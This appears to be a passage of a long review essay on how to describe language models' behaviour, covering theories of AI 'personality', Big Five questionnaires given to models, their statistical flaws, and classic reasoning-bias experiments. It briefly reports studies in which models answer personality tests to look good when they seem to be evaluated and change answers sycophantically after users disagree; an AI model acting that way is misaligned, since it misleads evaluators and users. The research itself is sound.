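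Both reasons could weaken. Networks that learned chess and Go only by playing themselves pursue wins without imitating anyone, so reinforcement learning (training by reward) can produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona. More post-training gives this more chance to happen, especially if developers train models on tasks that no character in a book has done, such as running factories from sensor readings. But text about earlier chatbots keeps entering the training data, so later models may have a well-documented but artificial character to adopt. The theory could then survive while ordinary human psychology became a poorer guide.

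Marks and colleagues are unsure whether their theory will hold as post-training continues to grow. Developers scaled up post-training substantially during 2025, and the researchers did not find that the theory became worse at predicting how assistants behave. They describe this as an intuition, so it is weak evidence that the theory will continue to hold.

### Explaining a model by its training task

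A different approach starts from the problem the network was trained to solve, and it doesn't require a character. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) takes the idea partly from biology. Clark's nutcrackers, birds that store thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds. Someone who knows what problem a bird has to solve can guess its strengths before testing it.

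Language models are trained mainly on autoregression, or predicting the next word, using text from the internet. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that models would therefore do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding works the same way whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

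The size of the shift also affected GPT-4's decoding. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, the model produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

A person who made that mistake might have been careless or bad at ciphers. The study also found that models were better at counting to 100 than to some smaller but rarer numbers, such as 59. The training-task account predicts this result, but neither of the human explanations does. This is also an advantage over the persona selection model, which can explain such errors afterwards as failed acting but doesn't predict where they will occur.

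McCoy and colleagues advise researchers to describe a model in its own terms first and then ask which parts of the description also apply to people, rather than starting with whether the model is like a human. There is often only one way to get an answer right and many ways to get it wrong, so an accurate model will look human on a test designed for people, and the test may miss errors that people never make. Some parts of the description probably will apply to people. People often read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if the daughter received the candle, and McCoy and colleagues think that people decoding a cipher would make similar corrections towards a more plausible sentence. In general, though, they expect people to rely less on probability than models do when a task calls for an exact procedure. They did not give people the same tasks, so this remains a conjecture.

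GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on almost every task, but its results still depended on probability in the same ways. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, but the gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort words that all began with the letter i. Even when accuracy was nearly equal, a rare task could take more reasoning. The model made acronyms from the second letters of words (a rare task) with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, but it used far more reasoning text to do so.

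The account can also explain o1's improvement, because a reward for correct reasoning shapes a model too. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-word prediction, partly because that phase was much longer than post-training. If a model received most of its training compute in post-training, then by the same logic researchers should look first at what its developers rewarded. Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may solve these tasks almost perfectly, so a new test would need harder versions or a measure of effort. The experiments also used tasks with a correct answer, so they are much less useful for predicting what a model will choose when no option is correct.

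### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that describing models requires new words. Its premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. For example, researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new label, such as "sentiment" with a small M for machine. Otherwise, they argue, researchers will assume that it matches the human concept in cases they have not checked.

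They also consider the view that scale will solve the problem, since larger models seem to share more and more concepts with people. They expect the gap to widen instead, because a system that outperforms people will do things people don't yet know how to do. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, surprised experts with its 37th move in a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol. Researchers later extracted chess concepts from another program, AlphaZero, and taught them to four elite grandmasters.

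These examples support the claim about superhuman systems better than the claim about language models, because AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, whereas a language model starts by imitating people. The comparison becomes more apt as rewards replace imitation in training, which is also when the persona selection model is most likely to become less accurate. The grandmasters learned the new concepts, so people can understand at least some concepts they don't already have.

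In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. They adjusted only the numbers that represent the new word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until using the word in a request produced one-sentence answers. They then asked the model for synonyms, and one of those it gave was "lack". Few English speakers would understand "Give me a lack answer" as a request to be brief, but it cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had no training on the invented word, from 37 sentences to 4.

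The wider results are more favourable to ordinary language. The researchers trained seven such words, for things like flattery and deliberately wrong answers. On average, a new word produced 92% of the change in behaviour shown in its training examples. Replacing the word with the model's own longer description of it in English still produced 83%. The researchers chose concepts that people understand, so the experiment shows that a model can attach an unexpected meaning to a human word. It doesn't test whether models have concepts that people could not describe in existing words.

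### Models as cultural technologies

Concepts from the study of human life need not be psychological. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses what many producers and buyers know into one number, so a buyer doesn't need to understand how anything is made. A government's categories condense a population in a similar way. These summaries are useful, but they leave out details that nobody can recover from them.

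Farrell and colleagues see a language model as a summary of human writing that can also rearrange what it summarises. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's replies. People see an agent in the model because they have always used stories about invented characters to pass on information, and because it is hard to think about large social systems, such as markets and states, without treating them as agents.

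This frame would lead a researcher to ask whose writing the summary preserves and whose it loses, more than psychological questions such as whether the model is agreeable. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones, which agrees with the training-task account. They worry that widespread use could make culture more uniform as a result.

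They are firm that scaling will not turn large models into intelligent agents. They argue that the models have no conception of truth and falsity and cannot, as humans and animals can, act on a changing world, revise their picture of it and form new goals. They allow that some other artificial system might do this one day. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

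The comparison with markets explains some things well, such as why a model gives better answers about well-documented subjects, but it is less helpful with systems that act. Marks and colleagues point to coding assistants that search a company's files for the information they need to finish a task, which neither a price nor a library catalogue does. Describing such an assistant as a summary of human writing doesn't help predict which file it will open next. Both theories treat the character in the chat as a kind of fiction, but they disagree about whether reasoning about that character is a good way to predict what the system will do.

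### Successful prediction as the test of belief

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably, across many situations, by assuming that it has them. In his view, there is no deeper fact left to discover about whether it "really" has them. Someone who wants to know what a chess computer will do next could trace the electric currents in it or read its program, but it is usually much easier to assume that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will make a sensible move. Dennett called this method the intentional stance.

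This view still rules out some attributions of beliefs and desires. Dennett pointed out that saying a lectern stays where it is because it wants to gains nothing, since anyone could already predict that it wouldn't move. Talk of beliefs has to improve on simpler descriptions, the same standard as in the previous section's comparison with a rival explanation. By that standard, reasoning about the Assistant as if it were a person is justified wherever it predicts better than the alternatives, whatever kind of thing a language model turns out to be.

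The intentional stance assumes a fairly rational system, one that believes what it has good reason to believe and acts on those beliefs. If more capable models make fewer senseless errors, explanations in terms of belief and desire should become more accurate. People discussing scale often combine this claim with the claim that models become more human, but the first can be true without the second. Extraversion and loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) are not part of being rational, so a model could lose any resemblance to people in these respects while explanations such as "it wants to finish the task" predicted its behavior better.

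Critics object that successful prediction isn't enough to show that a system has beliefs. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a limited length and looks up the next one. An observer could predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it, but Block thought it had no intelligence because it only looked up its answers. No real model could store that many replies, but a model that has memorised a well-known questionnaire does something similar on a small scale. Researchers using Dennett's test would detect this only if they also asked questions the model had not memorised. Successful prediction also doesn't show whether a state inside the model causes the behaviour.

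### What each account predicts

Some of these accounts do not address capability and post-training separately, so some entries in the table are implications that their proponents have not stated.

| Account | As capability grows | As post-training grows |
|---|---|---|
| Persona selection, operating system view | Inhuman errors fade and the Assistant becomes a more convincing character | The Assistant's traits may change, but its psychology still predicts the system |
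| Persona selection, router or shoggoth view | Better acting makes it harder to notice what the character doesn't explain | Goals that belong to no character become more likely, so psychology misses more |
| Training task | Accuracy rises, but rare tasks and improbable answers remain harder | The tasks that developers reward explain more of the behaviour |
| New words for machine concepts | Human concepts fit worse, especially where models outperform people | Human concepts fit worse where rewards replace imitation |
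| Cultural technology | Models summarise human writing better but do not become agents | Human ratings add to the summary, but the model is still not an agent |
| Intentional stance | Belief and desire predict better if models become more rational, while specifically human quirks may not | No fixed prediction: the concepts apply for as long as they predict well |

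## Personality questionnaires given to models

If the Assistant is a human-like character, a personality test is an obvious way to study it. Researchers have given models such tests since at least 2022, mostly questionnaires about the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists settled on these five traits because people's descriptions of themselves and others tend to vary along them. Models' answers may not vary in the same way, and even if they did, they might not predict models' behavior.

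### How a Big Five questionnaire works

A respondent reads short statements, called items, and rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The Big Five Inventory-2 (BFI-2) has 60 items, 12 for each trait. The IPIP-NEO-300 has 60 for each trait. Some items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement lowers the trait score, as agreeing with "I keep my cool" does for neuroticism. The scorer subtracts the answers to those items from 6 and then averages all the answers for the trait. The result is a self-report, a record of how respondents describe themselves.

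Behind the averaging is a statistical model of how a trait produces answers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues against giving human tests to AI systems, write the answer to item *i* as

X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>

Here ξ is the respondent's level of the trait. The intercept, α, is the expected answer from someone whose trait level is zero, which usually means average. The loading, λ, is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The error, ε, covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word. Researchers estimate the loadings from how answers vary together across many respondents, a method called factor analysis. If they standardize the trait and the answers, the square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains.

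Sühr and colleagues compare people's and GPT-4's answers to one BFI-2 item, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure openness. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on openness was .60, so openness explained about 36% of the variation in answers. When GPT-4 completed the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was .25, so openness explained only about 6%. The item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism (.24) and, negatively, on conscientiousness (−.21).

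A hundred runs of one model are more like one person filling in the form a hundred times than like a hundred people, and the variation in one person's answers need not follow the Big Five either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute. They also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 answered each one the same way every time. Studies that compare many models are closer to how psychologists study people.

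### What measurement invariance requires

The same equation gives an exact meaning to measurement invariance. For any trait level *y* and any group *g*, the distribution of answers, F, must satisfy

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Two respondents with the same level of a trait must have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. If the groups are people and models, an equally extraverted person and model should answer the extraversion items alike, apart from random error.

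Psychologists also test weaker forms of invariance. Metric invariance requires only that the loadings match. If they don't, a higher score in one of the groups may not mean more of the trait. Scalar invariance requires the intercepts to match too. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to deny having feelings, so that it disagrees with "I get upset easily" more than its other answers would predict. That item's intercept would be lower for the assistant than for people, and the assistant would look calmer than an equally neurotic person.

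A failure of invariance doesn't prove that models have no personality. Sühr and colleagues point out that the test may be flawed, or the construct may work differently in models. Either way, researchers can't use the scores to say that a model is more agreeable than the average person. The scores might still predict which of two models will behave more agreeably, but researchers have to test that separately.

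### Why consistent answers can mislead

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by showing that its items agree with one another. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For standardised answers, it depends on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

By convention, an alpha of .70 or more is acceptable. But items can agree because one trait affects them all or because something else does, such as the habit of answering towards one end of the scale. In the statistical model that Meyer and colleagues used to separate the two, θ stands for the trait and *b* for the habit:

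- score on a forward-keyed item = θ + *b* + error
- score on a reverse-keyed item, after the scorer has reversed it = θ − *b* + error

If a questionnaire has only forward-keyed items, the trait and the habit affect every score in the same direction, and alpha can't distinguish them. Reverse-keyed items expose the habit because the two affect their scores in opposite directions. Suppose the habit accounts for 85% of the systematic differences between respondents and the trait for 15%, which is close to what Meyer and colleagues found for models. If two forward-keyed items have a covariance of 100, a forward-keyed item and a reverse-keyed one will have a covariance of 15 − 85 = −70, even though both are supposed to measure the same trait.

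Contreras ran into this problem with an older Big Five questionnaire. Across 25 models, the forward-keyed extraversion items had an alpha of .93, which is excellent. With the reverse-keyed items included, alpha was .17. (Contreras dealt with this by using only the forward-keyed items in later comparisons, which restores a high alpha but leaves the habit of agreeing in the score.)

Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with the forward-keyed items for a trait agreed less with the reverse-keyed ones, with correlations between −.69 and −.82. Among 56 models, the correlations were positive for all five traits, from .61 to .81. Models that agreed more with "I worry about things" therefore also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool".

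This bias weakens only slightly with size. In 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, its correlation with the logarithm of size was between −.14 and −.25, and the decline was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, which were the most capable, were less biased. Their bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

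### The case for testing models' personality

The main evidence in favour comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. According to Contreras's summary, they gave Big Five questionnaires to 18 models and collected more than half a million answers. The strongest results came from the largest instruction-tuned models, whose trait scores correlated at about .80 to .90 with established human measures. Prompts that assigned a personality also changed the models' subsequent writing in the expected direction.

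An early version of the study produced varied answers by giving the model invented personas, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practised yoga every day. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) later reused these personas. When two measures of extraversion correlate highly across personas, a model that made one character more outgoing than another on the first measure usually did so on the second. A fixed habit of agreeing couldn't produce that result, because it would affect every character equally. But the result reflects the model's skill at simulating characters, which is weak evidence about the Assistant's own character.

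Sühr and colleagues found considerably lower reliability in the models they tested in 2023 than that early version reported for Google's models. They suggested that Google's models might be better at simulating a range of personalities, or that the other study's questionnaire was more reliable because it was longer. Length alone could make a large difference. If the average correlation between items is .20, the formula for standardized alpha gives .75 for the 12 items per trait in the BFI-2 and .94 for the 60 in the IPIP-NEO-300.

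### The missing five traits

Some studies compare a model's average scores with those of people and find a human-looking profile. This test is very easy to pass. Average scores on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one human reference sample cited in the position paper by Sühr and colleagues. A model that answered 4 to everything would score 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones. If each trait had equal numbers of both, the model would average 3 on every trait, which is within the human range.

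A harder test is whether the answers separate into the same five groups as people's do. Sühr and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on the BFI-2, with 100 completed questionnaires in each condition. In people, each item loads mainly on its own trait, but none of the models showed this pattern, with or without personas. With personas, alpha was .70 or higher for every model and at least .90 for GPT-4, compared with .87 for people. Yet the five-trait structure fitted the answers badly, scoring between .24 and .58 across the three models on a common index of fit where 1 is perfect and .95 is acceptable.

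People don't pass this test easily either. Human answers to another Big Five questionnaire scored .71 on the same index. The BFI-2's developers reached or came close to acceptable values only after adding three sub-traits for each trait and a general tendency to agree to their model. When Sühr and colleagues applied that fuller model to the language models' answers, the calculation failed to reach a solution. The comparison therefore shows a large difference between people and these models, but it doesn't show that the test works perfectly for people or fails completely for the models.

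In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models from 49 families. They first judged whether the items in five questionnaires on the Big Five traits made sense for a language model. The original items did not cover the traits well enough, but adapted versions could. Even so, the models' answers to the questionnaire they chose did not separate into five traits. Four of the traits merged into one, with correlations of .92 or higher, so models that scored high on one of the four also scored high on the other three.

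Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. The questionnaire may fail to detect real differences, or developers may have trained their assistants towards much the same character. The second explanation is compatible with the persona selection model and would make a Big Five score nearly useless for choosing between assistants. It would not support applying the five traits to models, however, because respondents with the same character provide no evidence that openness and agreeableness are separate traits in them.

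### Answering to make a good impression

One explanation for the merged traits is that models give whichever answers sound best, which psychologists call social desirability bias. According to Contreras, *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) found that scores moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as models answered more items. The models seemed to recognise that someone was evaluating them, and the bias grew with capability.

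Reverse-keyed items can't expose this bias. Someone who wants to seem agreeable will agree with kind statements and disagree with unkind ones, just as a truly agreeable person would. In the equations above, the bias would count as part of θ, the trait.

Meyer and colleagues found that models scored close to the midpoint on every trait, which seems to conflict with this. The two results may be compatible, though, because Meyer and colleagues presented each item in a new conversation, so the model had no earlier items to indicate that it was taking a personality test. Their sample also included many small models. A study could settle the matter by giving the same models the same items both in separate conversations and in a single one.

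Post-training probably contributes to the bias. *The Personality Illusion* compared six small base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found the tuned ones more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Zierahn and colleagues also compared base and tuned models, and their results suggested a shift towards desirable traits. More capable models have often had more post-training, which could partly explain why Salecha and colleagues found more bias in more capable models.

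Larger models may be slightly less prone to agreeing with every statement, while more capable models appear to present themselves more favourably. These favourable answers may be accurate rather than biased, since developers train assistants to be considerate and careful. To find out, researchers have to observe how the models behave.

### Whether the scores predict behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* tested this in 12 instruction-tuned models, six of them small and six large. Besides the Big Five, the models answered a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and working towards goals. The researchers then adapted tasks from psychology:

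- To measure risk-taking, they had the model decide how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earn points and bad cards lose them.
- To measure stereotyping, they had it pair names associated with different social groups with positive or negative words.
- To measure two kinds of honesty, they compared its confidence in factual answers with its accuracy, and with its confidence when it looked at the answer again.
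- To measure sycophancy, they checked whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

Research on people suggests the direction of most links between personality traits and behavior on the tasks. For example, more extraverted people take more risks, and people with more self-regulation stereotype less. In the models, only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, where guessing would give 50%.

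The larger models did somewhat better. In the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 43–50% of the links were in the same direction as in humans, compared with 64% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% in GPT-4o and 82% in the largest Qwen model, which has 235 billion parameters. Only the 82% result was statistically distinguishable from chance. With 12 models and the usual 95% threshold, there would be a 46% probability of at least one such result even if no model had a real link, assuming the results are independent. The trend is suggestive, but it rests on few models.

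The figures for single models have a further weakness. They come from repeated runs of each model, with three system prompts, three settings for output randomness and three repetitions of each combination. They therefore show whether a model takes more risks under the conditions in which it calls itself more extraverted, whereas psychologists usually ask whether extraverted people take more risks than other people. If a trait were perfectly stable, the model's self-report would hardly vary between runs, and this method would find no link even if the trait affected everything the model did.

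The researchers also tried to change the traits directly by telling models to adopt a persona. For an agreeable persona, they tested how well a model's answers predicted whether it had received the instruction. When self-reported agreeableness was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the model had received it were about 50 times higher. A similar rise in sycophancy multiplied those odds by only 1.03, although with one of the three prompt styles it multiplied them by nearly 1.4. A persona with strong self-control also changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

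This result is compatible with Serapio-García and colleagues' finding that assigned personalities affected what models wrote, because a model can adopt a character's tone without making the character's decisions. Their study measured how well a personality came through in text, whereas *The Personality Illusion* measured choices, such as how many cards to turn over.

### A questionnaire written for language models

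All these tests measured human traits, which may not suit models. Contreras's 300 items instead cover twelve kinds of behaviour that researchers have observed in models. Of these, 240 are statements to rate, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 describe a situation and offer four responses. Contreras avoided words about feelings and asked only about observable tendencies.

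The 25 models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Contreras used half of each model's 30 runs to find groups of related items and the other half to check them. The same five groups, containing 100 of the items, appeared in both halves:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement.
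- Guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
- Boldness: being original, confident and opinionated.
- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help.

To see how the models behaved, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. The 151 human raters scored 300 of these replies on the five qualities. Three language models rated all 2,500, except that none rated replies from its own developer's models.

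Human and model judges broadly agreed about which models had more of each quality, with an average correlation of .51. The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was only .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18).

| Quality | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and human ratings, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
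| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 | .31 | .71 |

The last column estimates what the correlation would be if the measurements contained no random error. To get it, one divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. For verbosity, this gives .40 / √.31 ≈ .72. (Contreras reports .71, a difference that probably comes from rounding. The correction also allows for error in the self-reports, but they were so stable that it makes almost no difference.)

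The corrected figure is weak evidence that models can report their own verbosity accurately. The confidence interval for the original correlation of .40 runs from −.18 to .70, and applying the same correction to both ends gives a range from about −.3 to more than 1, the highest value a correlation can have. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to confirm a correlation of .40. The verbosity scale also has few reverse-keyed items, so a model could score high partly through a tendency to agree with items. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words in a model's replies (r = .12).

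The near-zero correlation for guardedness is more informative, because people rated guardedness more reliably than any other quality, so noisy ratings can't explain it. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations below average, but people rated it slightly above average.

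However, most of the requests were not designed to bring out guardedness, which may have hidden a link. The correlation rose to .35 on the four that were, fell to −.42 on the four designed to bring out responsiveness, and averaged .01 across all five qualities. Each figure is based on so few ratings that these differences may well be due to chance.

Another possibility is that models behave differently when they answer a survey. Contreras found that models' rankings on rated statements were unrelated to their rankings on multiple-choice situations (average correlation −.07), even when both covered the same kind of behaviour. If two kinds of self-report differ this much, it isn't surprising that one of them fails to match open conversation.

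For one quality, responsiveness, self-reports correlated more strongly with model judges' ratings (.53) than with people's (.18). A developer who checked the questionnaire only against model judges might therefore conclude that it worked. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = .04), and Contreras did not correct for comparing several qualities.

The study is a preprint by one author, and its sample of 25 models is small, particularly since some come from the same developer. Contreras registered the plan in advance and lists the departures from it, one of which corrects a scoring error that had produced a positive correlation for guardedness. The average result would be hard to reverse without much larger correlations than these, but the figures for individual qualities could easily change in a bigger study.

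### Would tests designed for AI do better?

In a position paper, Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop "principled, AI-specific tests instead". They compare current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot had died. They want researchers to find the ways models really differ, and they suggest that anxiety might mean nothing for a model while other traits might apply only to models.

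Contreras's questionnaire tests part of this proposal. It separated the models well, with average self-reported responsiveness ranging from 1.49 for Gemma 3 27B to 3.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the five qualities had a reliable correlation with a Big Five trait, so the questionnaire was not just measuring the old traits under new names. But even with the human vocabulary replaced, it failed to predict behaviour, apart from the uncertain result for verbosity.

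Someone who favours AI-specific tests could object that this questionnaire was not good enough. Its five-part structure scored only .53 to .65 on a fit index for which the 2023 study used .95 as the standard, and, like the BFI-2, it had a high alpha despite the poor fit. Contreras answers that scores on this index fall when each quality has many items, and relies instead on finding the same groups in separate runs. The objection would be stronger if the self-reports had been unstable. For guardedness, both the self-reports and the human ratings showed stable differences between models, but the two sets of differences did not match.

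A better defence of tests made for AI is that they don't have to be questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can change a model's training, its prompt or the order of the answer options and observe the effect, which is much harder with people. A test of guardedness could present borderline requests and record how often the model refuses them. Contreras's results are evidence against asking models to describe themselves, but not against tests like this, and Contreras also recommends judging models by samples of their behaviour.

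In a behavioural test, a model may choose an option only because it prefers that option's label. Meyer and colleagues therefore argue that a test should include some gambles where the risky option is labelled A and others where it is labelled B, just as a questionnaire needs reverse-keyed items.

A test that applies only to models can't show whether they resemble people, so researchers studying that question still need measures that work for both. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that rapid progress makes it hard to say which population of models a new test should represent. Contreras's group of verbosity items, for example, changed substantially when the analysis left out OpenAI's four models. If researchers have to rebuild a test for each generation of models, they can't directly compare scores across versions to see whether a trait strengthens or weakens with scale.

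## Psychology and economics experiments repeated on models

Researchers can give people and models the same problem and compare what they do, without asking either to describe themselves. Psychologists and economists have spent decades designing problems on which many people make the same mistake. A model may answer correctly, make the usual human mistake, or make a different one. Fit here means how closely a model's default answers match the pattern of human answers.

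### A trap that newer models avoid

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 cents. But the bat would then cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so

*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10

and *x* is 0.05, or 5 cents. The problem belongs to the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check the first answer that comes to mind.

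*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) used 150 new problems of three types, because the original bat-and-ball problem and its solution are easy to find online. Some imitate the bat-and-ball problem. Others imitate a puzzle that asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5. In the rest, something doubles every day. For example, if a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days, the cave is half full on day 59, but the tempting answer is day 30.

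The researchers gave these problems to people and to ten OpenAI models. The table shows some of the results, with the total variation distance from people's answers calculated from the other columns.

| | Correct | Intuitive mistake | Other answer | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% | 57% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 33% |
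| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 40% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 58% |

As the GPT-3 models grew, they missed the point less often but more often made the same mistake as people. The largest ones made it more often than people did. ChatGPT-4 never made this mistake and was almost always right, so its answers differed from people's about as much as those of the much weaker GPT-3-curie.

The models also answered 50 questions with a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). These questions need no arithmetic, but the pattern was the same. GPT-3-davinci-003 accepted the false assumption in 72% of them, and ChatGPT-4 identified the error in 88%.

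Why the mistake disappeared is less clear. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning, but ChatGPT-4 still got 88% of the reflection problems right when told to give only a short answer. Practice may be part of the explanation, since GPT-3-davinci-003 went from 0% to 78% on problems like the bat and ball when given 30 solved examples. OpenAI published little about how it trained ChatGPT, so Hagendorff and colleagues could only speculate.

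An earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), removed the "more than" phrase that tempts people to subtract. GPT-3-davinci-003 then answered every problem of that type correctly. The phrase misled both the model and people, but this doesn't show that the same process caused their mistakes.

Other reasoning tests from that period produced fewer human-like mistakes. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, most of the models' wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 made human-like mistakes most often, but in only 21.7% of cases. GPT-4 had the largest share of answers classed as human-like, 73.3%, but that figure includes correct answers reached by sound reasoning.

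Newer models have also avoided the tempting wrong answers. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated classic tests on the latest commercial models and no longer found the old errors. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) reports that an AI system called Jev answered 99% of the 150 reflection problems correctly, though it chose from four options, which is easier than producing an answer. Jev was also right on 96% of control problems where the intuitive answer is correct, so it had not just learned to avoid tempting answers.

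### Models that see tricks where there are none

A riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which removes the puzzle because Monday is three days after Friday. They made 30 pairs, each with a riddle and its altered version, and gave them to 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

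People solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. The models solved 84.9% of the real riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones. About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick.

Memory seems to be part of the cause. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that could recite more riddles also solved more of them. But when a model had memorised a riddle more fully, it was less likely to solve the altered version. The training-task account from the section on theories would predict this, because familiar text makes a model more likely to give the usual ending. The human concept of mental laziness predicts the opposite error, accepting the literal reading.

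All nine models answered without extended reasoning, and the evidence on whether it would have helped is mixed. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. They did far worse on these than on the originals, and prompting them to think in a structured way narrowed the gap but didn't close it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a case in which reasoning led to a worse answer. In a version of Fibonacci's puzzle about multiplying rabbits, the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population stays the same, while a reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and produced the Fibonacci sequence. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the nine models in the riddle study, took most of the altered riddles literally, so the problem may not last.

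Reasoning models, like people, take longer over harder problems. But *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reports that, on the same problem, models write more when they get it wrong than when they get it right, while people spend longer when they get it right.

### Beliefs and preferences

Reflection problems and riddles have correct answers, but many choices about money do not. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models on both kinds of question. They asked 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 16 questions from research on human biases, 100 times each. Ten of the questions were about beliefs and six were about preferences.

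One belief question tests for the gambler's fallacy, such as thinking that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Probability theory gives the right answer. A preference question, adapted here, works as follows:

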